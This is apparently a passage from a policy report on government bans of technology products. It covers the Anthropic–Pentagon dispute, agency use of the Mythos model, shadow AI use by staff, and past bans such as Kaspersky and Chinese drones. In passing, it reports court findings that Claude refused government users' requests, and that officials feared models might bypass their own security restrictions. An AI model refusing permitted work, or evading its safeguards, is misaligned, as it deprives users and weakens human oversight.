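Lin did not believe the government really held this fear, because its actions were inconsistent with such a fear. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". On 17 April Amodei had constructive talks with senior White House officials about working together on Mythos. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that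 the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and did not require the Pentagon to buy anything.

The Mythos talks are strong but not conclusive evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. A government might distrust a supplier's model in its targeting software and still want to use it to find flaws in code, where engineers can check each result. Lin noted that the government had submitted no evidence to explain the talks.

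The appeals court reached the opposite result on the other designation. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority".

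The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by being stubborn about terms. Section 4713 sets a standard that is easier to meet, because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

The courts also read the same events differently. Lin examined a case in which Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's role in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. Lin considered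 these minor incidents that the government had inflated afterwards. The majority in Washington was more willing to let the Pentagon decide how much uncertainty it could accept in wartime. That is a reasonable view of a court's role, but it offers little evidence of whether the Pentagon was truly worried.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had strongly criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. At the same hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, might be enough to justify the decision. By that standard the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI company it fell out with, since every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*,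 pointed out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Some outside commentators agreed with at least part of this argument. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology industry association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors could no longer tell what might make them a risk. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,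 Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Mythos at the NSA and CISA

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that makes Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity work. The company had briefed senior officials on the model before letting anyone outside use it, and later gave access to government partners. Around the same time, news reports said the White House budget office was preparing procedures to let agencies use Mythos, and that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier, in response to Trump's order.

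An Anthropic executive said in a sworn declaration that government partners had access to Mythos, and the government did not rebut this. The claim that the NSA was one of them comes from press reports. Lin cited those reports but did not need to verify them, because the White House talks were enough to support her argument.

In June the administration appeared to change direction, using export controls to restrict Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, because it said the models might bypass their own security restrictions. FedScoop reported that the government and Anthropic agreed on guardrails within weeks and the government lifted the controls. Export controls limit whom a company may supply, not which tools agencies may use, but these suggest that officials thought the models powerful enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands. In July, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported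 that CISA was using Mythos to audit government code.

### Whether the NSA broke a rule

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so both the president's restrictions and the Pentagon's applied to it. By mid-April, only one set was clearly in force.

| Restriction | In force in mid-April? | Effect on the NSA's use of Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's ban | No, suspended on 26 March | None while suspended |
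| Section 3252 designation | No, suspended on 26 March | None while suspended |
| The 180-day removal memo | Doubtful | It gave existing products until September, and did not obviously permit new ones |
| Section 4713 designation | Yes | It bars purchases from Anthropic, directly or through a subcontractor |

The memo's status is doubtful because Lin's order lists it among the documents that put the section 3252 designation into effect. The injunction suspended the memo's deadline and exemption process if the memo rested on that designation alone, but the memo may have remained in effect if it also carried out the section 4713 designation.

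Whether the NSA defied the surviving designation then depends on how it got Mythos. The statute behind the designation lets an agency take "covered procurement actions", such as refusing to contract with a supplier. If the NSA bought Mythos after 3 March without an exemption, it probably defied the designation. If Anthropic instead gave the agency access through its cybersecurity programme, there may have been no purchase for the designation to bar. Anthropic stated in its declaration that it committed resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers", which is consistent with the NSA getting access without a purchase but doesn't prove it.

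A third possibility is that the Pentagon granted an exemption. Officials might well have found no viable alternative to Mythos, in which case the NSA complied with the rule.

On this evidence, the NSA more likely used a gap or an exemption than broke a rule. Using a gap would still count as circumvention, because Hegseth had told the department to find "a better and more patriotic service", and seven weeks later one of its largest agencies was reportedly adopting the same company's newest model.

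CISA, a simpler case, appears to have broken no rules. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which the Pentagon's designation does not cover. DHS ordered firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools in March to carry out Trump's ban, but Lin had suspended that ban more than three months before Reuters published its report.

Both agencies probably wanted Mythos because it was good at finding flaws in software. Officials' quick return to a company they had just banned supports this. But nobody has published a test comparing Mythos with the models the agencies could have used instead, and if access was free, price may have influenced them too. The episode's value as evidence that agencies go around restrictions to get more capable models also depends on which court was right about the ban. If the Pentagon really feared sabotage, officials wanted Mythos enough to accept a risk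 they had called unacceptable in March. If Lin was right and the government never feared sabotage, they gave up very little by using it.

### Seven months to remove Claude

Claude was much harder to remove from military systems than from a civilian agency's website. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that the department would need more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic tools it was using in operations in Iran.

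Contractors had to do some of the work. One of them, Palantir, runs the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyze intelligence and choose targets. Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Any replacement also had to pass security reviews before it could enter a classified system. One expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

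These switching costs would have slowed the Pentagon down however good the rival models were.

Parts of the military still moved away from Claude quickly. Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs a Marine Corps technology project, said on 20 March that the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago". He said the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was praising his own project, but he was also admitting that the department had missed its deadline.

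The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether by 5 October, according to a BBC report cited by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. He put the delay at about two months and attributed it to the number of systems that contained Claude. The delay was closer to five weeks when measured from the memo's deadline. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, also put it at a little over a month and complained that nobody had explained it.

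The missed deadline and Mythos can both be cited as evidence that the ban failed, but the deadline is weak evidence. The Pentagon finished a six-month job in seven months while using some of the software it was replacing to fight a war. A court had also suspended the section 3252 designation for most of that time, so the department may have had no binding deadline, but it removed Claude anyway. In the GCC High case, wide use had persuaded reviewers to approve a product they distrusted, whereas here the department accepted the burden of switching.

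This is partly because the department's leaders were committed to the decision. Hegseth had called it final, and he and Michael had both staked their reputations on it, so officials below them could hardly expect to keep using Claude unnoticed.

Better substitutes also helped. Michael said that before the dispute the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which seems to conflict with Hegseth's remark in February about many other vendors. Both may be true if rivals were willing to sell but did not yet have their models in classified systems. By September the department had versions of ChatGPT and of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Michael said that Maven's users liked the new ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He had an interest in saying so and gave no test results. But if the other companies were only just behind in February,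 they could easily have caught up in a few months.

One official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less content. This person pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. Little of that difference seems to come from the ban. The official complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. Claude would also have been slow to use with those limits. The gap was mostly between a full commercial product and a restricted official one, and the Pentagon could narrow it without readmitting Anthropic.

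Claude and Mythos are useful to compare because the supplier, the leaders and the year were the same. The Pentagon gave up the model that had close rivals, while at least one of its agencies reportedly adopted the newer one, which may have had none. This is what one would expect if capability pressure influenced the decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the injunction came between the two decisions, relations with the White House had improved, and finding bugs is a less contentious use than picking targets.

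### Whose restrictions gave way

The government restricted which company its agencies could use, and Anthropic restricted what its customers could do with Claude. Only the first is a government's own restriction. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, it would have broken a contract and perhaps the law, but it would not have been going around its own rule.

Anthropic kept its two limits despite the threat of losing its government business and, by its own estimate, billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The Pentagon did not accept the limits and turned to suppliers that, according to Hegseth, had never raised such concerns. The limits therefore no longer restrain the department's work with AI and apply only to customers who still use Anthropic's models.

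The government began narrowing its exclusion of Anthropic almost from the start. Hegseth had forbidden military contractors "any commercial activity" with the company. In court, the Justice Department read the section 3252 designation far more narrowly, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. Under that reading, contractors could use Claude for other customers, including other federal agencies. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The government's lawyers may have offered this reading more to save a weak order than to keep a good tool available.

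Lin suspended the government-wide ban in March, agencies reportedly began using Mythos in April, and Lin ruled the ban unlawful in August. At the end of November, only the section 4713 designation remained. It covers only the Pentagon and its contractors, and the full appeals court may still reconsider it.

The terms on which the NSA uses Mythos are not public. They matter more for the NSA than for most agencies because its work is surveillance, and one of Anthropic's two limits forbids mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic may have kept that limit, or relaxed it for a programme confined to defending software. Even if it kept the limit, it might not be able to check whether the NSA complies. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the prompts the Pentagon sent to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. If Mythos runs under similar arrangements, Anthropic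 has to trust the NSA to comply.

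## Staff use of unapproved AI tools: what surveys and access records show

The NSA needed Anthropic's cooperation to use Mythos, but any civil servant with a browser can open a free chatbot and paste in a government document. This is usually called "shadow AI", which *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, by the French state inspectors Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026), describes as spontaneous, unregulated use. The term covers a lot of harmless behaviour, which surveys seldom separate from rule-breaking. For example, a teacher who plans a lesson with ChatGPT may not be breaking any rule, but a social worker who pastes in a child's case notes probably is.

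### How many public servants use unapproved tools

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful academic survey. In March 2025 the researchers asked 3,362 public sector workers whether they had used AI in their jobs and whether their organisation had adopted it, but didn't ask directly about approval.

| Region | Respondents | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
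|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 999 | 55% | 36% |
| United States | 950 | 70% | 32% |
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | Just over 50% |
| Seven EU countries | 568 | 65% | 19% |

The gap between the last two columns suggests that many workers found these tools for themselves, but it doesn't measure how many broke a rule. An employer that has not adopted AI may still let staff use a public chatbot, and workers may not know what their employer has adopted. The usage figures also include people who have since stopped. In the EU, 41% of respondents worked in education, where 86% had used some form of AI and only 22% said their organisation had adopted it.

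The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website whose members take surveys for money, and paid about £1.20 for a seven-minute survey. They give no response rate, but it would mean little because members choose which surveys to take. Prolific's members are probably more comfortable with technology than their colleagues, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce, so the true levels in March 2025 were probably lower. They have probably risen since, because the same research group found only 22% of British respondents using generative AI in 2023.

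In a survey for Thomson Reuters' 2026 report on professional work, about 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned, compared with 34% of professionals across all industries. "Not sanctioned" could mean that the employer had forbidden the tool or had never considered it. In Canada, KPMG (2025) found that half of the public servants who used AI at work relied on publicly available tools, while 22% of public sector organisations had adopted AI. Both companies have a commercial interest in AI adoption, since Thomson Reuters sells AI software to professionals and KPMG sells advice on adopting AI.

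Two smaller polls had similar results but add little evidence. In a webinar poll by the accountants' body CPA Australia (2025), 40% of public sector employees said they used public AI tools for work and 24% used tools from their employer. The NZ Herald reported that a New Zealand union surveyed 900 members and 94% said their use of AI was self-initiated. The alternative was use that the job required, so the 94% could include people who had chosen to use an approved tool.

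Governments could ask their own staff about unapproved AI use, but the British government has not yet done so in its Civil Service People Survey. The survey first included questions on AI in autumn 2025 (Dunton, 2026, *People Survey 2025*). One was whether AI saved people an hour or more a week, and a quarter said yes. The other was how far they expected AI to change their jobs.

### The reasons staff give

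These surveys provide much more information about how many people use AI than about why they picked an unapproved tool. Around 80% of the generative AI users whom Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed said it made them more productive, and more than 70% used it to write emails. Those answers compare using AI with not using it, so they don't show whether ChatGPT did the job better than an approved alternative.

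Staff often have no approved AI tool, so the permitted alternative is to do the work by hand. Even a mediocre chatbot may be a large improvement on that. So when staff say they used ChatGPT because their employer gave them nothing, they are also describing capability pressure, although a fairly modest approved product might relieve it.

Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* is the main evidence that poor provision of AI tools and support causes staff to use AI in unapproved ways. In workplaces with little access to AI tools and support, 64% of enthusiastic AI users had used personal logins for work, and 70% had used AI without their manager knowing. According to its *Methodology*, the polling firm surveyed 3,335 public servants from panels of paid volunteers in late 2025, about 300 in each of ten countries.

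These findings warrant caution because Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the work, and the percentages describe only enthusiasts. More seriously, Public First says its access score partly measures whether workers use workplace tools "rather than personal or shadow systems". A workplace where many staff use personal logins would tend to score low for that reason alone, so the link between poor access and unapproved use is partly built into the index.

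An Australian case counts against the idea that staff use unapproved AI tools because they work better. Staff at the Housing Development Authority in New South Wales used an unapproved tool for administrative work, and a review judged that the tools they already had were more effective for it (iTnews, *NSW Housing Development Authority largely cleared on shadow AI use*). In the Netherlands, employees of the city of Eindhoven uploaded personal data to public AI tools. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026), an article on a Dutch law firm's website, attributed this to "ignorance and convenience".

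Staff may well be unaware of the rules. The British government published a framework for generative AI in January 2024, and 14 months later only 8% of British respondents told Esnaashari and colleagues that they had heard of it.

### What access records add

Network records show which websites staff opened, without relying on what staff tell researchers. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), from the information commissioner's office in the Australian state of Victoria (OVIC), covers a worker who used ChatGPT to draft a report in a court case. Nearly 900 employees of the worker's department, almost 13% of its staff, had visited the ChatGPT site in the second half of 2023, according to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*. The department reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with signs that someone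 might have used ChatGPT to draft documents.

The worker said that ChatGPT saved time and made the work look more professional. Colleagues had known for months that the worker was using it and had watched demonstrations. The worker's use of ChatGPT resembles the front-line shortcuts that Lipsky described.

*Fault Lines* (2026), a British study, found something similar. Local council staff said colleagues were using ChatGPT "secretly" and pasting in sensitive case notes. One said that well over a thousand people a month were reaching ChatGPT through the council's network.

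Access records don't distinguish someone who opened the site once out of curiosity from someone who used it to write court reports. They also don't show use on personal phones.

### DeepSeek at the Defense Department

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that briefly became the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Defense Department staff connected their work computers to Chinese servers to use it for at least two days before the department's network agency moved to block it on 28 January, a defence official told Bloomberg. The next day some staff saw a "Website Blocked" notice while others could still get in, according to The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

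Whether these employees broke a rule depends on where they worked. The Navy had banned DeepSeek a few days earlier and said it already had guidance against using open-source AI for official work. The Air Force had no rule on DeepSeek, though it restricted what staff could enter into commercial AI systems. A 2024 Army memo had discouraged commands from banning generative AI outright.

Military personnel had also been downloading earlier versions of DeepSeek's code since autumn 2024. Security teams didn't object because they hadn't realised the code was Chinese, so it is hard to blame the people who downloaded it.

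Thousands of Defense Department staff were meanwhile using DeepSeek lawfully through Ask Sage, an authorised platform that did not connect them directly to Chinese servers. That figure comes from the platform's founder, who had a product to promote. But if staff could use the model through an approved route, a lack of capable approved tools explains little of the traffic to the Chinese website. Curiosity about a product in the news more likely explains it, although some staff may not have had access to Ask Sage.

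Senator Ted Budd (2025) wrote to the Pentagon's chief information officer about the episode and cited the inspector general's 2023 report on the department's use of mobile apps.

Once agencies had blocked DeepSeek, few people seem to have tried to reach it. The Agriculture Department counted one attempt in the months after it blocked the tool on 28 January, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. The department did not say how many people had tried earlier. Still, only one attempt in such a large department suggests that a block can work when staff have little need for the tool. A former official told FedScoop that Congress would do more good by giving staff something better than DeepSeek than by formally banning it.

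### ChatGPT at the cybersecurity agency

The Department of Homeland Security barred most of its employees from using ChatGPT in 2025, and CISA, its cybersecurity agency, blocked the site by default. Madhu Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director, obtained permission to use it that summer. In January 2026 Politico reported that he had uploaded sensitive contracting documents, none of them classified, to a public version of ChatGPT and set off several automated security warnings.

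MeriTalk's Hansen reported that CISA replied that he had permission "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". If that is accurate, he had a waiver, and using ChatGPT did not in itself break a rule. Uploading those documents may have broken one, depending on the terms of the permission, which CISA has not published.

CISA said he last used ChatGPT in mid-July under a temporary exception, but Politico's sources put some of the warnings in the first week of August. If Politico is right and the exception had ended by then, he was using a blocked tool without permission.

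His reason for using ChatGPT is unknown. Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to him on 5 February asking why he had sought permission, what its limits were and which documents he had uploaded. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) attributed the episode to the convenience of chatbots. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has shown which approved tools he had or whether he tried them.

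### Whether approved tools reduce unapproved use

If staff use public chatbots because they have nothing else, unapproved use should fall once an agency supplies a good approved one. Agencies have published figures only on use of the approved tools. GSA's *General Services Administration employees’ GenAI usage and support needs* reports that 35% of the agency's employees tried its internal chatbot in the first five weeks. Take-up was quick, but the figure doesn't show whether any of those employees had been using ChatGPT before, or whether they stopped.

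The Pentagon's numbers are much larger. Its GenAI.mil platform had 80,000 users when it launched in December 2025 and 1.5 million about six months later, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's AI work, said few people used it at first because they didn't know where to find it or what the rules allowed.

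Many of GenAI.mil's users may have moved from another approved tool rather than from shadow AI. About 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, an earlier approved chatbot that the department shut down at the end of 2025, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Some users complained that the older tools were better.

GenAI.mil originally offered only Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department added approved versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. The platform had 1.7 million users by then, according to Fortune (2026). The surveys of unapproved use all came before the additions, so they can't show what effect these had.

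A private sector comparison gives some reason to expect that approved tools will only partly reduce the use of unapproved ones. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in many countries and industries. Of the employees who regularly used AI for work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Those figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both, perhaps because the public tools were better at some tasks. Similarly, the Pentagon official who pays for Claude at home finds it far quicker than the department's tools.

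An agency could test without much difficulty whether supplying an approved model affects staff use of public chatbots. It could count visits to those chatbots from its network for a few months before and after supplying the model, and compare them with visits from an office that had to wait. The count would miss use on personal phones.

### What self-reports miss

People who hide their use of AI from a manager may also hide it in a survey, especially one their employer runs. In the study of 48,000 people, 61% said they had avoided revealing when they used AI, and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies.

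Others break rules without knowing it. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* warned that grammar checkers and report editors now contain AI features that can send text to outside companies. An employee who uses one could truthfully deny using an unapproved chatbot. Surveys undercount unapproved use because some employees hide it and others don't realize they are doing it. Surveys also overcount it when they rely on panels of keen internet users, and nobody knows which error is larger.

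The number of users is also a poor measure of harm, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a synonym and someone who uploads a child's file both answer yes to the same survey question.

Self-reports are weak evidence about quality as well. The Australian government's evaluation of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which used 5,765 licences in the first half of 2024, relied entirely on users' assessments of their own work, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*. People who enjoy using a tool may overestimate how much it helps them. Showing that a forbidden chatbot works better than an approved one requires giving both the same task and checking the results.

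### Why an employee's breach says less than an agency's purchase

An employee can start using a forbidden tool in a few minutes, whereas an agency usually needs a budget, a contract and the agreement of several officials authorized to act for it before it can buy one. The Defense Department has about three million people, so some will break almost any rule, even one its leaders sincerely support. Their violations are evidence about training and enforcement, and only indirectly about what the government wants.

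Leaders' responses to unapproved use are better evidence. The Pentagon began blocking DeepSeek within days, which suggests that it meant to keep staff off Chinese servers, even though the block was incomplete. In Victoria, the worker's colleagues knew about the ChatGPT use for months and it continued, so at least one team had stopped treating it as a problem. The permission at CISA is stronger evidence than either, because someone with authority decided that the head of the agency could use a tool that most of the department could not.

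An agency that supplies an approved version of a tool its staff already use can seem to be giving in. FedRAMP's reviewers partly did give in when they approved GCC High, because they still doubted its security. An approved ChatGPT is easier to defend if it keeps government data under government control, because agencies kept staff off the public version mainly to protect that data.

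## Bans that held, and how they differ

If capability pressure decides how long a ban lasts, agencies should obey bans on products they can easily replace and get around bans on products they can't. The Agriculture Department's block on DeepSeek fits this pattern, since hardly anyone there seems to have wanted the chatbot, but one blocked website is a weak test. The US government's bans on Kaspersky antivirus software, TikTok and Chinese drones are better tests, and agencies mostly obeyed all three for years, although the drones were much harder to replace than the software.

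### Kaspersky software

Kaspersky Lab is a Moscow company whose antivirus software, like that of its rivals, can read every file on a computer. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove the software, fearing that Russian intelligence could use it to spy. The order, reproduced in CISA's *BOD 17-01*, gave agencies 30 days to find the software, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to begin removing it. They then had to report to DHS every 30 days until they finished.

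Two months later, a DHS official told a hearing that 94% of agencies had reported and that about 15% of those had found Kaspersky products, according to the House Science Committee's *A Survey of Compliance with the DHS Directive* (2018). Most of the agencies that found the software had received it in a larger package of security services and had never chosen it, according to Nextgov's *Kaspersky Software Found at 15% of Federal Agencies* (2017). NASA had used a rival product since 2010, and the Pentagon had licences for two. For most agencies, the ban therefore left almost no capability gap. DHS could also check some of their reports against its own monitoring of their networks. By April 2018, according to DHS, every agency had either found no Kaspersky software or acted to remove it.

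Kaspersky's code was harder to deal with when it was inside other companies' products. The DHS order did not cover this code. Congress banned it starting in October 2018 but provided no money for new equipment. "It's messy, and it's going to take way longer than a year," an official said in The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Can't Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks*. Kirstjen Nielsen, then Secretary of Homeland Security, told senators that many suppliers hadn't known the code was in their products, The Washington Times (2018) reported.

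Some Kaspersky software stayed on government systems after the U.S. ban. *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban* (Brewster, 2019) reported that a security company had detected it on two military networks and eight other government networks. In 2024, the security-ratings company Bitsight saw several federal bodies contacting Kaspersky's update servers, according to *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban* (Umbelino and Olcott). *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban* reported that Bitsight counted 19 American government agencies doing so that November, but did not say how many were federal. Some of this traffic may have come from security researchers studying the servers.

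The pressure to keep capable technology explains little of the Russian code that remained. An agency that doesn't know its firewall contains Russian code can't be keeping the code for its quality, and one that does know may be keeping it only because it can't afford a new firewall.

### TikTok on government phones

Most civil servants don't need TikTok for their work either. Congress banned the app from federal devices in December 2022 because its Chinese owner, ByteDance, might have to give user data to the Chinese government. *"No TikTok on Government Devices" Implementation Guidance* (Young, 2023) gave agencies 30 days to remove it. Agency heads could grant exceptions for law enforcement, national security or security research for up to a year at a time, but only where TikTok was critical to the mission and no alternative was viable.

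The IRS had blocked TikTok on 6,300 phones before the law passed. But its criminal investigators had more than 2,800 phones that could still reach the site, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2023). The investigators had not requested an exception. They told the auditors they didn't need TikTok on these phones because they had another way to reach it if an investigation required it. The IRS nevertheless refused to block the phones and promised a procedure for exceptions, which was already ten months overdue. The auditors did not report whether anyone had used TikTok on the phones. This looks like neglect by a division that managed its own phones, and the auditors found no sign that investigators were keeping the access because they valued it.

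The White House had a stronger reason to want TikTok. It opened an official account in August 2025, when ByteDance still owned the app. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the administration wanted to reach "as many audiences and platforms as possible", according to The Dispatch's *The White House's Troubling Foray Onto TikTok*. No permitted app could give it access to TikTok's audience.

Whether the account broke the ban depends on which devices staff used, and the White House would not say. Staff may have posted from private phones, but that might still have broken the ban, because the budget office had told the IRS auditors in 2023 that its guidance covered any device used for an agency's work, including employees' own.

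The Justice Department then reinterpreted the law. In January 2026 ByteDance sold most of TikTok's American business to a joint venture and kept 19.9%. The statute bans apps from any entity "owned by" ByteDance, and the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that "owned" means controlled. The office took its facts about the venture's independence from a letter by the venture's general counsel. It conceded that a comparison with the 2024 law on TikTok's sale "could point in either direction" on its own. The reading is defensible, because a shareholder with a fifth of a company doesn't usually run it. But it can't justify the account that the White House opened five months before the sale.

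*Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) withdrew the guidance on 10 August. Several agencies had already opened TikTok accounts on 21 July, according to NOTUS's *Federal Employees Can Use TikTok Again*. They had waited for the lawyers even though the White House had been posting for eleven months, which suggests that the ban still restrained departments with less power to ignore it. Congress, Texas and Virginia still ban TikTok on official devices, according to Net Influencer.

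### Chinese drones

The Interior Department gave up a much more useful tool. It manages about 500 million acres of public land and uses drones to map terrain, count wildlife and watch fires. In early 2020 it grounded nearly 1,000 drones, except in emergencies, because of fears about Chinese-made parts. That October it let staff buy Pentagon-approved models from five manufacturers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Concerns Over Chinese Made Drones Continue*.

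Officials said the approved drones were a poor replacement. In a January 2021 memo to the incoming Biden administration, quoted by DroneLife, they wrote that relying on them cut the department's "sensor capabilities by 95 per cent". The approved drones were built for a particular military mission and would meet only about 20% of Interior's requirements. They also cost 8 to 14 times as much as the department's earlier drones.

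These are the most precise figures for a capability gap in any of the cases, but they come from officials who wanted the policy changed. DroneDJ (2021) found that approved drones cost $7,800 to $21,000, while the government models from DJI, the largest Chinese maker, averaged $2,100. The approved drones therefore cost about 4 to 10 times as much, which is still a large difference. DroneDJ also misread the memo when it described the approved drones as "only 20% as effective". The 20% is the share of jobs the drones can do, and they may do those jobs perfectly well.

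Interior still mostly obeyed the drone restrictions. The bureaus GAO examined for *Federal Lands* (2024) had halted all nonemergency drone flights during the grounding. In June 2024 they still could not buy noncompliant drones, except under new exemptions for wildfire management and search and rescue. Most of their drones were wearing out. The department had ordered 98 compliant ones that fiscal year and received 46 by April, according to GAO figures quoted by Digital Camera World. Universities studying wildlife or archaeological sites on Interior's land often had to stop flying too, because their own drones didn't comply.

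The FBI and the Secret Service had no such ban, and in July 2021 the FBI bought 19 DJI drones and the Secret Service bought eight. The Secret Service made its purchase three days after the Pentagon had called the company's products a potential threat to national security. The FBI justified its purchase by saying that no other consumer drone combined "all these capabilities at an acceptable cost", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal agencies buy drones from company Defense Department says poses 'potential threats'*. Axios' *U.S. government buying risky Chinese drones* (2021) found that the wording of the contracts cast doubt on some experts' view that the agencies might only be studying the drones.

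The FBI and the Secret Service did not go around any restriction when they made their purchases, because the Pentagon's rules did not apply to them and Congress had not yet passed a general ban. Their purchases show what agencies do when they are under pressure to get a capability and are free to buy it. Interior was, by its own account, under at least as much pressure, but a rule stopped it. The agencies differ in many other ways, but the contrast is some evidence that a restriction can hold even when the permitted substitute is much worse.

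The Pentagon's own ban had exceptions. In September 2020 Air Force special operations troops bought 57 DJI drones for training and other purposes, according to DroneXL's *U.S. Air Force bought 57 DJI drones in September* (2020). The ban allowed purchases for practising countermeasures, so the Air Force complied if it bought the drones for that kind of training. The later American Security Drone Act banned Chinese drones across the government but exempted the security departments, including Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 118-87*. Congress gave the broadest exemptions to departments that could cite national security, although Interior had documented the larger loss.

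### Total Information Awareness

In 2003 Congress tried to stop a programme rather than a product. Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon research effort to find terrorists by searching credit card, medical, travel and other records. The Pentagon had requested $169.2 million for it for fiscal year 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*. After a public outcry, Congress cut off the money and closed the office that ran it.

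Parts of the work moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters. PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games*, which summarises a National Journal investigation, describes a $19 million contract for a prototype of the whole system, which officials renamed Basketball, and a $3.7 million contract for software to help analysts anticipate attacks, which became Topsail. Congress had also left alone a separate $64 million programme at the same office that used some of the same researchers, according to an Associated Press report quoted in *Total Information Awareness, Disguised And Alive*, a post on the technology site Slashdot.

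IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* reported at the time that the committee that voted to end the programme also allowed some of its projects to continue elsewhere. If those included the two that moved, the agencies were using a permission the public hadn't noticed, rather than defying Congress as PR Watch suggests. The case is also poor evidence about capability, because the system was an unfinished prototype and nobody had shown that it found terrorists better than existing methods.

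The move may have made the remaining work more intrusive. The National Journal, quoted by Daily Kos, reported that the new office may have dropped or scaled back the original prototype's privacy-protection technology.

### Foreign chips and AI agents in China

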